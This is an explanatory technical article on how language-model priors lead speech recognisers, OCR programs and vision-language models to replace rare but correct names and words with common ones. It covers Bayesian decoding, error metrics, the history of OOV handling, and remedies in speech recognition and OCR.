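# When learned priors override faithful reproduction in transcription and editing models

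## How a model comes to correct what it should copy

Transcription converts speech or an image of a page into text. Speech recognisers and optical character recognition (OCR) programs do this, and large language models now do it too. Language models also edit, which means fixing the faults in a text and leaving the rest alone. Most of these systems combine the input with learned expectations about which words are likely. These expectations help them recognise many unclear words, but also cause a characteristic error in which the system replaces a rare but correct spelling, surname or place name with a more common one, and the result reads well.

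A plain case appears in *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, a comparison of conversion tools by the DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible publishing. The test document was the 317-page final report of the Canadian inquiry into the Nova Scotia shootings of April 2020, which began in the community of Portapique. Mistral OCR, a commercial service built on a language model, wrote "Portuguese" for "Portapique" three to five times in each of its five runs. Marker, another conversion tool, changed the name "Michaella" to "Michaela" and the occupation "denturist" to "dentist" in all seven of its runs. The print was clear enough to read. ABBYY FineReader, an older kind of OCR program that the testers describe as having no language model, kept the wording throughout. Its only errors in about 68,000 words were seven accented or foreign letters, six of which disappeared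 when the testers switched on French.

Fidelity is how closely the output matches what someone said or wrote, including its errors and unusual forms. By that standard, "Michaela" is arguably worse than a garble like "Micbaella", because a proofreader would notice the garble.

### Weighing evidence against expectation

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, a textbook chapter, give the standard account of how such a choice works. A system receives an input x, which may be a stretch of audio, an image or a typed word, and has to choose among candidate texts w. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate:

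P(w|x) = P(x|w) × P(w) / P(x)

The factor P(x|w), called the evidence or likelihood, is how probable the recording x would be if the speaker had said w. The factor P(w), called the prior, is the probability of w before considering the input, which a system estimates from frequencies in its training data. P(x) is the same for every candidate, so the system can ignore it and pick the w with the largest product P(x|w) × P(w). In 1948 Claude Shannon described language as a signal sent through a noisy channel, and in 1967 Raviv at IBM combined a prior with a likelihood for character recognition. Recent neural networks do not usually multiply two separate numbers, but the product is still a good description of how they learn to balance evidence and prior.

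A caller to a phone line that records surnames might give a name with the long vowel that some Smyths use, as in "scythe". The recording fits "Smyth" 20 times better than "Smith", but Smith is 100 times more common, so the prior favors it by 100 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 5 to 1 for Smith, and the system writes "Smith". This is prior override, in which the output follows the prior although the input supports a different, rarer text.

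The system is working correctly here. If the prior is accurate, five out of six such recordings do come from Smiths, and no other rule makes fewer mistakes in total. Suppose 10,000 Smiths and 100 Smyths call the line. Eighty of the Smyths produce the long-vowel recording, and so do 400 of the Smiths, because of accent or a bad connection. Those rates, 80% and 4%, give the 20 to 1 ratio. A system that went by the sound alone would misname 400 Smiths and 20 Smyths, for 420 errors in all. A system that applies Bayes' rule writes "Smith" for everybody and makes 100 errors, all of them on Smyths' names.

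Real odds can be far more lopsided. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of the typed phrase "two of thew", where "thew" is a rare word for muscular strength. They assume that people type the word they intend 95% of the time. The evidence then favours "thew" over "the" by about 136,000 to 1, but after "two of" the prior favours "the" by about 4.8 million to 1, so the combined odds favour "the" by about 35 to 1. That correction is almost always right, but the model also makes it in the rare case where the writer meant "thew". Jurafsky and Martin warn that the basic method tends to replace correct rare words, including names, with more common ones. One safeguard they describe is to change a word only when the correction scores higher than the original by a set margin.

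Another is to weaken the prior by raising it to a power λ, so that the system maximises P(x|w) × P(w)^λ. Speech engineers call this exponent the language model weight. With λ = 0.5, the prior odds for Smith fall from 100 to 1 to their square root, 10 to 1. The evidence still favours Smyth by 20 to 1, so Smyth now wins by 2 to 1. On the phone line, the system now transcribes 80 of the 100 Smyths correctly, but it also turns 400 Smiths into Smyths. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Developers usually tune λ on a sample of test data. If they tune it to minimise total errors, and the two probabilities are accurate, they will end up back at a setting that writes "Smith" for everyone.

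The argument so far assumes that the prior is accurate for the material at hand, and often it isn't. The ratio of 100 to 1 describes a whole population and is badly wrong for recordings made at a Smyth family reunion. Likewise, in the Nova Scotia report, "Portapique" is an ordinary word and far more probable than "Portuguese", whatever their ratio in general text. When the prior doesn't fit the material, overriding the source doesn't even reduce the total number of errors.

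### Errors that look alike in the output

A fluent wrong word in a transcript can have several origins, and the word alone rarely shows which one is at work.

When the input carries no information, every candidate transcription explains it equally well, so the output depends on the prior alone. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, ran 17 open-source OCR systems on 175 microfilmed pages from the years of the Uruguayan dictatorship. Many were vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a large language model that writes the output. On a patch with no recoverable text, most of the vision-language models they compared wrote plausible words, even when instructed to mark unreadable passages. A human editor who filled such a gap would put the guess in brackets. Different models wrote different words for the same patch, as one would expect if the words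 came from the models and not from the page.

In a misreading, the evidence itself is faulty. Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn’t Catch That*, tested speech recognisers on San Francisco street names and cite "Font" transcribed as "Bont". Word frequency is a poor explanation, since "Bont" is hardly the more common word; the system misheard a consonant. Gardella and colleagues likewise count an "e" read as a "c" on a degraded page as an ordinary recognition error. One of the DAISY cases involves the same two letters but is harder to classify. Google's Gemini transcribed the surname Mae as "Mac", and it may have confused two similar shapes or been pulled towards a familiar string. When the testers added an instruction to transcribe verbatim, Gemini got the name right in all five runs. This is only weak evidence of an override, because the wrong version came from a single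 run.

In a true override, the model has the evidence it needs, but its output departs from it. In the Uruguayan documents, Gardella and colleagues found that vision-language models replaced one person's name with another's and one country with another, mostly where the page was clearly legible. Because each replacement was the same kind of word as the original, the sentences stayed grammatical. When a vision-language model replaces a legible altered word with the usual one, the fault is called rewriting. A practical check is whether a second reader or a simpler program can read the word, as FineReader did with "Portapique".

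Normalisation, the replacement of a form with its standard equivalent, is a fault only if nobody asked for it. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) had one speaker read 106 English messages aloud and prepared two correct texts for each, the script and a record of what the speaker said, including repeats and self-corrections. On the messages read in a quiet room, a clean-up setting in Gemini lowered the error rate against the script from 6.9% to 3.9%. Against the record, the clean-up setting scored 4.6% and the verbatim setting 3.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. So cleaning up has a large advantage only for someone who wants the message and does not care about the hesitations, which is usually true of people dictating emails but not of court reporters.

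Manuscript editors decide in advance how much to correct by choosing a level of transcription. Rosselli Del Turco (2025), in *TEI markup for digital facsimiles and diplomatic editions*, defines a diplomatic transcription as one that respects the original spelling and layout, leaves evident errors uncorrected and does not expand abbreviations. Driscoll's *Levels of transcription* puts fully modernised texts at the opposite end, with "semi-diplomatic" and "semi-normalized" versions between. Usage varies, however. In Menota's *Levels of text representation*, a guide for medieval Norse texts, abbreviations are expanded at the "diplomatic" level and kept only at a stricter "facsimile" level. A request for a diplomatic transcription should therefore specify how to treat abbreviations.

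### Why the usual scores hide lost names

Researchers score a transcript by lining it up with a correct reference text using the fewest possible edits. The alignment yields three sorts of error: substitutions (S), where one word stands in for another; deletions (D), where a word is missing; and insertions (I), where there is an extra word. If the reference has N words, the word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

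It can exceed 100%, because extra words count as errors too. The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation over characters.

Suppose an interview of 1,000 words contains ten surnames, and a system gets seven of them wrong along with 13 other words. Its word error rate (WER) is 20 / 1,000, or 2%, which is a very good score even though 70% of the names are wrong. If each wrong name is off by one letter and the text has 5,000 characters, the seven errors add 0.14 percentage points to the character error rate (CER).

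In the dictation test by Mansoor and colleagues, names were 183 of 10,776 words. Deepgram's recogniser, which they ran without its custom-vocabulary option, transcribed 81.4% of the name words correctly and 91.1% of the others. That gap of 9.7 points adds about 0.2 points to its WER, and getting every name wrong would add only 1.7. Names were too few to affect WER much, whether or not they are harder to transcribe. The test is modest evidence that they are harder, because only Deepgram's gap, out of 13, remained clear after a correction for the number of comparisons.

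Short utterances give a speech model less context. Zhou and colleagues had 78 speakers in the United States say "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco street names. Whisper-Large, an open speech model from OpenAI, had an overall word error rate of 14% but got 27% of the street names wrong, even though the scoring accepted spellings that sound the same. On average, the 15 models in the study got 44% of the street names wrong.

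Comparisons between systems have the same problem. On the Uruguayan pages, the best vision-language model had a median CER of 1.72%, against 5.74% for the best traditional OCR system, but the vision-language models were the ones that replaced people and countries with others. Error rates also influence development. Anyone who uses them to choose between the two phone-line settings will pick the one with 100 errors over the one with 420, even though the first never writes "Smyth".

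### Manuscript copyists

Human copyists made this mistake too, and the scholars who edit their manuscripts have a rule of thumb for correcting it. Willis (1994), in *The Science of Blunders*, gives an example from the Greek poet Archilochus. A later author quotes him as calling on Apollo to "point out" the guilty (*semaine*), while a papyrus has Apollo "afflict" them (*pemaine*). The standard Greek dictionary gives about 140 occurrences of the first verb and about 30 of the second, so a copyist is more likely to have turned the rare word into the common one than the reverse. Willis thought a little knowledge of a language was the most dangerous amount for a copyist to have. Someone with no Latin copies letter by letter and gets only letters wrong, and someone with perfect Latin will not write nonsense, but someone with some Latin replaces unusual words with more familiar ones. Editors therefore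 follow the maxim *difficilior lectio potior*, "the more difficult reading is to be preferred", where "difficult" means difficult for the copyist, not for the modern scholar. The University of Helsinki's *Lectio difficilior, lectio potior* credits Jean Le Clerc with the first clear statement of the rule, in 1697, and gives "banalisation" as a name for the easier reading. The rule needs at least two versions to compare, and Willis points out that nobody had any reason to suspect *semaine* until the papyrus was found.

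## Speech recognition with a separate language model, 1970s to 2000s

Speech recognisers from the 1970s to the 2000s used one model for the acoustic evidence and another for the prior over word sequences, and engineers trained the two on different data. Because the models were separate, it is fairly easy to see which one made a recogniser miss a rare word.

IBM started a speech recognition group in 1972. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that the company feared computers would soon be powerful enough for everyone, and that speech looked like a good way to use up computing time. Only four of the early members knew anything about speech. Jelinek, who led the group, and Lalit Bahl had both written theses in information theory, so they treated the speaker as the sending end of a noisy channel. Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer (1983), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to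 Continuous Speech Recognition*, formulated recognition as a decoding problem, using statistical models fitted to data. The group called the model of P(x|w) the acoustic model and that of P(w) the language model, and both names are still used.

For its acoustic model, the early IBM system represented speech as a string of symbols from an alphabet of 200, one for each hundredth of a second. A pronunciation lexicon listed every word as a sequence of speech sounds, or phones, so that "table" became T EI B L. Each phone had a hidden Markov model (HMM), a chain of states that emits symbols with probabilities learned from recordings and can stay in one state for longer when the speaker is slow. Joining the phone models gave a model of a word, and joining the word models gave a model of a sentence. P(x|w) is the probability that the sentence model would emit the observed symbols. The system could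 score any word in the lexicon, even if nobody said it in the training recordings.

The recogniser then has to find the best sentence. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10^43 ten-word strings, so the search builds sentences from left to right and drops those that score too far below the best so far. Jelinek's group knew that this method could miss the best answer and used it anyway. The search can drop a rare word because of its low prior before the rest of the sentence can support it.

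### Rare words in the counts

At first the group recognised sentences from an artificial grammar, for which they knew the true P(w). Around 1978 they moved on to a 5,000-word vocabulary and sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, read aloud with pauses between the words. They called the system Tangora, after a champion typist. By the time Bahl, Brown and colleagues published *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition System* (1988), its vocabulary had grown to 20,000 words.

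For real English they had to estimate P(w). They used trigrams, which predict each word from the two before it:

P(w₃|w₁,w₂) = C(w₁,w₂,w₃) / C(w₁,w₂)

Here C is the number of times a sequence occurs in the training text. If a perfectly good sequence never occurs there, its probability is zero, and then, as Jelinek points out, the recogniser is bound to make an error when someone says it. The group's remedy was smoothing, which gives unseen sequences a little probability. Their first version mixed the frequency of the word after the previous two words, after the previous word, and on its own:

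P(w₃|w₁,w₂) = a·f(w₃|w₁,w₂) + b·f(w₃|w₂) + c·f(w₃), where a + b + c = 1

Suppose, for example, that in the training text "Smith" follows "call Doctor" 1% of the time, follows "Doctor" 0.8% of the time and makes up 0.05% of all words. "Smyth" is 100 times rarer overall and never follows "Doctor". With the weights a, b and c at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the model gives Smith a probability of 0.845% after "call Doctor" and Smyth 0.00005%, a ratio of about 17,000 to 1. Smyth is no longer impossible, but there is presumably about one Doctor Smyth for every hundred Doctor Smiths, so the model's ratio is 170 times too high. As a result, a recording that favours Smyth by 1,000 to 1 is transcribed as Smith when it should be Smyth.

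Smoothing methods then improved. Slava Katz's back-off model uses shorter word sequences when the longer one is missing from the training text, and Kneser-Ney smoothing later replaced it. Neither method provides much information about which words tend to appear near a word that occurs only once or twice in that text.

Engineers also found that multiplying the two models directly worked badly. Speechmatics' *How to introduce external language models in the RNNT* gives the usual reason, that the acoustic model underestimates P(x|w) because it assumes its pieces of evidence are independent. Adjacent slices of a vowel, each a hundredth of a second long, are much alike, but an HMM counts each as new evidence. Suppose every slice of the long vowel in "Smyth" favours that name by 1.35 to 1. Ten slices multiply to 20 to 1, but if they contain only as much information as five independent slices, the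 proper figure is about 4.5 to 1. A language model weight λ of 2 compensates by squaring the prior odds for Smith, from 100 to 10,000. The acoustic odds stay at 20 for Smyth, and the candidates rank in the same order as they would with correct evidence.

So a language model weight above 1 can be a correction, not necessarily a sign that the prior is too strong. But the weight is normally a single constant, as Sato, Moriya and colleagues note in *Revisiting Dynamic Adjustment of Language Model Scaling Factor for Automatic Speech Recognition*. In *Log-linear model combination with word-dependent scaling factors*, Hoffmeister, Liang and colleagues (2009) tried different weights for different words and pronunciations on Mandarin broadcasts, which reduced errors over all words by only 2% in relative terms.

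A second constant, the word insertion penalty, deals with length. Each extra word multiplies another probability below 1 into P(w), so the language model favours sentences with fewer words, and a large λ makes this worse. The recogniser therefore multiplies the score by a constant for every word it outputs:

score = P(x|w) × P(w)^λ × kⁿ, where n is the number of words

The word insertion penalty, k, can also be a bonus. Setting k too low removes short words from the transcript, and setting it too high adds many spurious ones.

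### Words outside the lexicon

The search covers only words in the lexicon. A surname that isn't there has, in effect, a prior of zero, so the recogniser can't output it, however clear the recording. Asadi, Schwartz and Makhoul (1989), in *Automatic Detection Of New Words In A Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*, noted that recognisers always replace an out-of-vocabulary (OOV) word with known words and give the speaker no sign of what went wrong.

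Hetherington (1995), in *A Characterization of the Problem of New, Out-of-Vocabulary Words*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, set out to measure how often this happens and how much damage it does. For spoken questions about air travel, a vocabulary of about 650 words was enough to bring the OOV rate down to 1%. For the *Wall Street Journal* the same rate took about 65,000 words, collected from 4 million words of text. Choosing the most frequent words from a larger body of text does better, as in these figures from the thesis:

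| Source of the vocabulary | Size | Test text | OOV rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 20,000 | *Wall Street Journal* | 2.4% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 40,000 | *Wall Street Journal* | 1.1% |
| *New York Times* | 40,000 | *New York Times* | 2.5% |
| *New York Times* | 40,000 | *Wall Street Journal* | 3.0% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 40,000 | *New York Times* | 7.0% |

At an OOV rate of 1%, 17% of the sentences contained at least one OOV word. The shared tests of the period mostly hid this problem. One major American task used sentences generated from a closed word list, so it had no OOV words. In the 1993 *Wall Street Journal* tests, the 5,000-word condition had none either, and for the 20,000-word condition the organisers kept only text made up of the 64,000 most common words.

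Hetherington measured how many errors missing words cause by removing 1,135 words, mainly names of cities, airports, states and airlines, from the 2,461-word vocabulary of an MIT recogniser. The full and reduced versions transcribed the same 1,449 utterances about air travel. Only the vocabulary differed, so any extra errors came from the missing words, which made up 12.7% of the words in the test. The word error rate rose from 8.1% to 26.7%, or 1.46 extra errors for each missing word spoken. About 1.2 of these fell on the missing word itself, which the recogniser often replaced with several short words, and about 0.27 on its neighbours.

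Some replacements sounded like the original words, so that "Houston" became "interested" and "Indianapolis" became "give me the list". Others fit the sentence, as when "Cleveland" became "Oakland". In 45% of cases the replacement belonged to the same class of word as the original, such as another city. Vision-language models made the same kind of swap in the Uruguayan documents thirty years later. Swaps within a class are harder to catch because the result still makes sense. A booking system would look up flights to Oakland, whereas "give me the list" is obviously wrong in the middle of a request for a flight.

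The error rate for words next to a single out-of-vocabulary (OOV) word rose from 6.5% to 23.3%. Known words between two OOV words were affected more, with their error rate rising from 6.1% to 38.8%. More than half of these were the word "to", as in a request to fly from one missing city to another. The full system got "to" wrong only 3.2% of the time, but with the shorter word list the recogniser often absorbed it into the long word it had substituted for the city. Hetherington expected a language model with a longer memory to spread the errors further, but the increase next to an OOV word was about the same with a two-word model as with a four-word one, partly because swapping one city for another leaves the rest of the sentence just as probable.

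The ratio depends on the task. Travel requests naming cities missing from the vocabulary are an extreme case, with many OOV words close together in short sentences of a fixed form. Still, if 1.46 errors per OOV word held for the 1993 newspaper test, where 2.27% of the words in the development data were OOV, OOV words would account for about 3 points of the best 20,000-word system's 11.2% error rate.

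### Which known words fail

A recogniser can get a word wrong even when the word is in its lexicon. *Error-Responsive Feedback Mechanisms for Speech Recognizers* (Chase, 1997) describes a "blame assignment" system that uses the correct transcript to sort a recogniser's errors into categories. Some categories can feed automatic adaptation, and others are more useful to a person. The system can do this because the acoustic and language models are separate and can score any text, including the correct transcript. If the correct transcript has a better acoustic score than the recogniser's output but a worse language model score, the error is a prior override.

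Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning (2010), in *Which words are hard to recognize?*, looked for the properties of words that recognisers get wrong. They analysed the output of two of the best systems of 2004, one led by SRI and one from Cambridge, on 72 telephone conversations with 144 speakers. The systems had error rates of 18.8% and 17.0%. Only 145 of about 72,000 ordinary words (0.2%) were out of vocabulary. By then, a large lexicon had nearly removed that problem for everyday conversation, so almost all the errors were on words the systems could have output.

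For every word, they recorded its frequency, trigram probability, length, number of similar-sounding words, and the pitch, loudness and speed with which the speaker said it. They then fitted a regression on these properties to predict which words the recognizer got wrong, allowing for differences between speakers and between words. Analyzing the properties together matters because they are correlated. For example, rare words tend to be long, and length helps recognition.

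Recognition errors were much more common on improbable words. Word frequency and trigram probability each had a strong independent effect, with trigram probability having the stronger one, and the odds of an error rose almost steadily as the logarithm of the probability fell. Removing the two probability measures from the model of the SRI system worsened its fit by 664 points of log-likelihood, while removing all the pronunciation measures worsened it by 31. Differences between speakers mattered even more than probability (753 points), and none of the measured properties accounted for them.

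This is what one would expect if the prior overrides the evidence, but the study doesn't prove it, since the regression shows that improbable words fail and not what the recogniser wrote instead. The number of similar-sounding words, which slows people down when they hear words in isolation, made little difference. Goldwater and colleagues looked at the individual words that failed more often than their properties predicted and found many pairs such as "ask" and "asked", "than" and "and", or "him" and "them". They called these doubly confusable, because the two words sound alike and also fit the same sentences. (Some of the other cases were faults in the scoring, such as "yup" marked wrong against "yep".)

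Doubly confusable pairs and rare names cause errors for opposite reasons. Neither the acoustic model nor the language model can easily distinguish "they ask him" from "they asked him", so errors occur in both directions, and more context might resolve them. With Smith and Smyth, the language model always favors Smith because it is the more common name.

### Remedies and what they cost

Doubling the *Wall Street Journal* vocabulary from 20,000 to 40,000 words more than halved the OOV rate. Further additions help less, because the rarest words in one newspaper are of little use for another. Names made up about a third of the simulated OOV words in the *Wall Street Journal*, though more than 60% in calls to directory assistance. Hetherington cites a study by Suhm and colleagues in which 45% of OOV words were new inflections of words already on the list, so a recogniser that could build inflections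 would cover many of them without a longer list. If a listed name never appears in the training text, smoothing gives it one of the lowest probabilities, and an OOV error becomes a prior override.

Another approach lets the recogniser output "unknown word". Engineers add an entry to the lexicon, called a filler model, that accepts any sequence of phones. When no known word matches a stretch of speech well, the recogniser can choose the filler, and the system can mark the place or ask the speaker to spell the word. This improves fidelity, since a marked gap is better than a wrong city name. However, the filler can also match every known word, because known words are sequences of phones too.

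Asadi and colleagues tested this by removing 55 words, nearly all names, from the word list of a naval database task. Hetherington reports that their best filler caught 60 to 70% of the missing words, with false alarms at 2 to 6%. That filler was deliberately crude; a version with more detailed phone models matched known words too well and raised more false alarms without finding many more of the missing ones. In a Japanese test by Kita and colleagues, turning on the unknown-word model raised the overall error rate from 15.8% to 18.3%, but only 14 phrases had missing words, too few to conclude much. Later work on JUPITER, MIT's telephone weather service, replaced one general filler with eight, each for a different kind of word. This cut false alarms from 5.3% to 2.9% at a detection rate of 70%.

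Even a 2.9% false-alarm rate is high when OOV words are rare. If 100 of 10,000 words are OOV and the rate is a share of the known words, the filler correctly marks 70 OOV words and wrongly marks 287 known ones, so four out of five of its marks are wrong. Making the filler less probable reduces false alarms but also causes it to miss more real names, a tradeoff much like the one between misnaming Smiths and misnaming Smyths.

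Word classes deal with the prior directly. The language model predicts a class, such as "city" or "surname", from the context, and then a member of the class:

P(Smyth | call Doctor) = P(surname | call Doctor) × P(Smyth | surname)

Every surname now benefits from the statistics for surnames in general, and the odds for Smith over Smyth fall from 17,000 to 1 back to 100 to 1. Hetherington's recogniser had 53 classes, including cities, airlines and months. With the full word list, its error rate was 5.3% on the words missing from the shorter list, mostly city names and the like, and 8.5% on all other words. So names needn't be hard to recognise when they have their own classes and plenty of training text, as these did, but few surnames have both. Jelinek and colleagues at IBM placed new words without hand-made classes, by comparing each word's contexts with those of more common words and borrowing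 the statistics of its closest matches. Hetherington reports that this made the language model's probabilities for new words about ten times higher, with no significant loss on the old ones.

The drawback of a word class is that the language model treats its members as interchangeable. The recognizer can distinguish Cleveland from Oakland only by sound and by how frequent each is within the class. If Cleveland is missing from the class, the rest of the sentence does not make Oakland any less likely.

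With classes in place, a user can add words without retraining anything. Each new word needs a pronunciation, and Asadi and colleagues compared ways of getting one. Rules that convert spelling to sound did better than an automatic phonetic transcription of the user's voice. Using the rules to generate possible pronunciations and a single spoken example to choose among them did about as well as writing the pronunciation by hand. Rose and Lleida, in *Speech Recognition Using Automatically Derived Acoustic Baseforms*, derived pronunciations from spoken examples alone, which should suit names whose spelling is a poor guide to how they sound.

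A language model can treat a contact list as a class of words whose members change with the user. If a phone's owner knows one Smyth and no Smiths, the prior should favour "Smyth" over "Smith" after "call", and the contact list provides the information to do this. When the owner asks for somebody who isn't on the list, the same prior can lead the recogniser to transcribe the name of a similar-sounding contact instead.

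The last remedy keeps the first search unchanged and rescores its results. Hetherington's recogniser used a simple two-word language model in its first pass and kept a word graph, a compact record of all the sentences that had scored well. Rescoring the graph with a four-word class model cut the word error rate from 9.7% to 8.1%. The graph contained the exact correct sentence for 97.2% of the utterances, and always choosing the best sentence in the graph would have left an error rate of 0.5%. Engineers can also use the second pass to raise the scores of salient phrases, such as the names in a particular court case. Neural recognisers later gained a form of this called contextual biasing. Too large a bonus inserts phrases that nobody said. The 97.2% figure also comes from a test in which every word was in the lexicon. A name missing from the lexicon never enters the graph, so rescoring cannot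 recover it.

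## Dictionaries and word statistics in optical character recognition, 1980s to 2020

OCR programs combine evidence from the image with a prior over text, much as speech recognisers do with sound, but their engineers long gave the language model far less influence. Printed letters are easier to tell apart than speech sounds, so on a clean page word statistics can correct fewer errors and have more chances to introduce new ones.

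A classical OCR program finds the lines and words on a page, cuts each word image into pieces that should hold one character each, and passes the pieces to a shape classifier. The classifier returns a scored list of possible characters for each piece. The program then uses a word list, or statistics on which letters follow which, to choose among them. It needs this step because a capital I, a small l and the digit 1 look the same in many typefaces, and a bad cut can turn "m" into "rn".

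Easily overlooked details determine how much the statistics restrict the output. Kopec, Said and Popat (2002), in *N-Gram Language Models for Document Image Decoding*, describe a Xerox system that at first treated all characters as equally likely, so its output depended only on their shapes. They then added character n-grams, which predict each character from the one to four before it, with a language model weight like the one used in speech recognition. Errors fell by a factor of two to ten, depending on image quality and the details of the model. They tried two settings for letter sequences absent from the training text. One gave such a sequence a log-probability of −10,000, which in practice bans any name that contains it. The other treated the sequence as if it had occurred once, so an unfamiliar name could still be chosen if the image supported it.

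### Repairing the output afterwards

Commercial OCR programs gave researchers only the finished text, not the classifier's scores. Post-correction therefore applies the noisy channel a second time, with the OCR program itself as the channel. In *A Generative Probabilistic OCR Model for NLP Applications*, Kolak, Byrne and Resnik (2003) aligned OCR output with the correct text and counted how often the program substituted, dropped or inserted each letter. They estimated P(x|w) from these counts and P(w) with a trigram model.

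One example is the output "haner". It could come from "banker", if the program read b as h and dropped the k, or from "hacker", if it read either c or k as n and dropped the other. With the probabilities in the example, the evidence is about 0.00033 for "banker" and 0.00035 for "hacker". These are nearly equal, so the choice depends on the language model.

Kolak and colleagues tested their correction method on a French Bible read by an English OCR program, which had a word error rate of 18.3%. Correction reduced this to 6.8%, close to the 6.0% of a commercial French program on the same pages. With single characters and strings without letters excluded, the corrected text had a lower error rate than the French program's output, 3.2% against 5.0%. But Kolak and colleagues had put every word of the test text into the lexicon, so the test had no out-of-vocabulary words.

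### Why Smith distrusted word frequency

Users kept asking Ray Smith, who worked on the open-source OCR program Tesseract at Google, why he didn't use a dictionary, since the program made mistakes that any spelling checker could fix. Tesseract did use one, but Smith explained in *Limits on the Application of Frequency-based Language Models to OCR* (2011) that engineers set the language model's weight for the best average accuracy. A higher weight would fix some of the obvious errors but also produce more wrong dictionary words. A development version that took the best dictionary word among the classifier's candidates transcribed 8½” as "oven", with 8 as o, the 1 and the stroke as v, 2 as e and the inch mark as n.

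Large language models had greatly improved speech recognition, and Smith wanted to know why they had not done the same for OCR. He used the Google Books n-gram corpus, which counts words and word sequences in about 100 billion words of text. He took his statistics from books published in odd-numbered decades and tested on books from even-numbered decades. He simulated a classifier that misreads 2%, 1% or 0.2% of characters, with each error independent of the others. The classifier gives every character other than its top choice the same score, so its scores can't help the language model choose a replacement.

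Smith compared three rules for changing a word. The frequency rule replaces it with a commoner word one letter away if the ratio of their frequencies exceeds a threshold. The dictionary rule ignores frequency. It keeps any word that is on the list and replaces an unlisted word with a listed one, choosing at random if several fit. A hybrid rule also keeps listed words, but replaces an unlisted word with the most frequent candidate. These are the lowest word error rates he obtained with three-word sequences, where a word counts as listed if the sequence occurs in the training books:

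| Rule | 2% of characters misread | 1% misread | 0.2% misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 9.10% | 4.60% | 0.91% |
| Frequency | 3.23% | 1.72% | 0.43% |
| Dictionary | 3.83% | 1.89% | 0.37% |
| Hybrid | 1.82% | 0.86% | 0.16% |

Word frequency is a better guide than a plain word list when the classifier is poor, but the word list is better when the character error rate is 0.2%. In 100,000 words, the best classifier gets 910 wrong and 99,090 right, so a rule that spoils 1% of the correct words adds 991 errors and can remove at most 910. With the worst classifier, the same rule adds 909 errors but can remove up to 9,100.

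Raising the threshold protects correct words only slowly, because text contains many different rare words and most of them are one letter away from a more common word. Smith's example is a printed "arıd" with no dot, which may be "arid" or an "and" with a broken n. Between "terms" and "conditions", nearly every reader would choose "and", even if the writer was discussing rainfall. Smith concluded that when the classifier's first choice is a listed word, it is much more likely to be correct than the most probable word one letter away. This is why the hybrid does much better than either of the other rules.

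Smith warns in his abstract that a frequency-based model "can do more damage than good, unless carefully applied", but his figures support a narrower warning. At its best threshold, even the frequency rule removed about half the errors of the most accurate classifier. With single-word frequencies, it removed only a fifth, from 0.91% to 0.73%. The simulation contains no badly segmented characters, which makes it easier than real recognition, but it also lacks the useful scores that real classifiers give their second and third choices, which makes it harder.

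Smith therefore recommended an error model trained on the particular classifier's mistakes, like the one Kolak and colleagues had used for post-correction. Suppose a classifier misreads 0.2% of characters and spreads the errors evenly over 100 other shapes. It will turn a printed "e" into "c" 0.002% of the time, so a reading of "c" favours a printed "c" over a printed "e" by about 50,000 to 1. If half of all misread e's come out as "c", the rate is 0.1% and the ratio falls to about 1,000 to 1. A wildcard treats the two cases alike, whereas a table of real confusions makes it easy to change "c" to "e" and hard to change "x" to "o", so fewer rare words are close enough to a common word to be replaced by it.

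### A different result at the same conference

At the same 2011 conference, another Google group, Genzel, Popat and colleagues, reported in *Translation-Inspired OCR* that n-gram language modelling was "remarkably effective". They borrowed their methods from machine translation and tested them on synthetic and real data in five languages.

Differences between the two settings explain most of the disagreement. In Smith's simulation, the classifier produced a finished reading, and the language model was then used to find a letter to change. Genzel and colleagues integrated the language model into the search, combined its score with several others, and set the weights by training for the fewest errors. *Label Transition and Selection Pruning and Automatic Decoding Parameter Optimization* (Fujii, Genzel and colleagues, 2015) describes a later system from the group that considers many ways of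 dividing a line before settling on one. Its language model predicts characters, and the group avoided a dictionary partly because of the problem of out-of-vocabulary words. A character model still favours common letter sequences, but it can spell a name that was not in its training data.

The improvement varied by language. Fujii and colleagues report character error rates of 5.2% for Arabic, against 20.4% for Tesseract, 3.5% against 9.8% for Hindi, and 0.89% against 1.30% for English. Their system also had better classifiers, so the gaps don't measure the language model's effect alone, but they fit Smith's view that strong language models were still very useful for scripts that classifiers read badly. Language models were also useful for old print, where Berg-Kirkpatrick, Durrett and Klein (2013) cut word errors by 47% relative to Tesseract by modelling the text and the printing process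 together.

### Learning the vocabulary of a single book

Lee and Smith (2012), in *Improving Book OCR by Adaptive Language and Image Models*, observed that a book's topic words are "often unfairly demoted" because they are rare elsewhere. Their remedy was a second language model, a plain table of word frequencies that the program builds from its own reading of the book. A word enters the table if the OCR engine recognises it as a dictionary word or is very confident about it, or if the general model finds nothing to correct. Unlisted words can also enter if they are frequent, read with high confidence and have no plausible alternative. The prior is then the larger of the two estimates:

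P(w) = max{P_book(w), P_general(w)}

If "Portapique" accounts for one word in a thousand in an inquiry report and one in a hundred million in general text, this rule raises its prior probability by a factor of 100,000.

The system tries to correct only unlisted words, and it considers all occurrences of a word together. If "thinx" appears four times, it combines the evidence from the four contexts to arrive at "think", then checks each occurrence separately in case one should be "thank". Every proposed change must also pass an image check. To change "fmanCial" to "financial", the system checks whether that "m" looks like the "in" found elsewhere in the book and whether the "C" could be lowercase.

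Word errors fell by 22.6% on the 2 million words used for development and by 16.1% on a separate test set of 6 million words. The test figure is a better guide than the 25% in the paper's abstract. But in one book the system consistently replaced an accented foreign name with a more common English one, and Lee and Smith concluded that the image check was too lenient.

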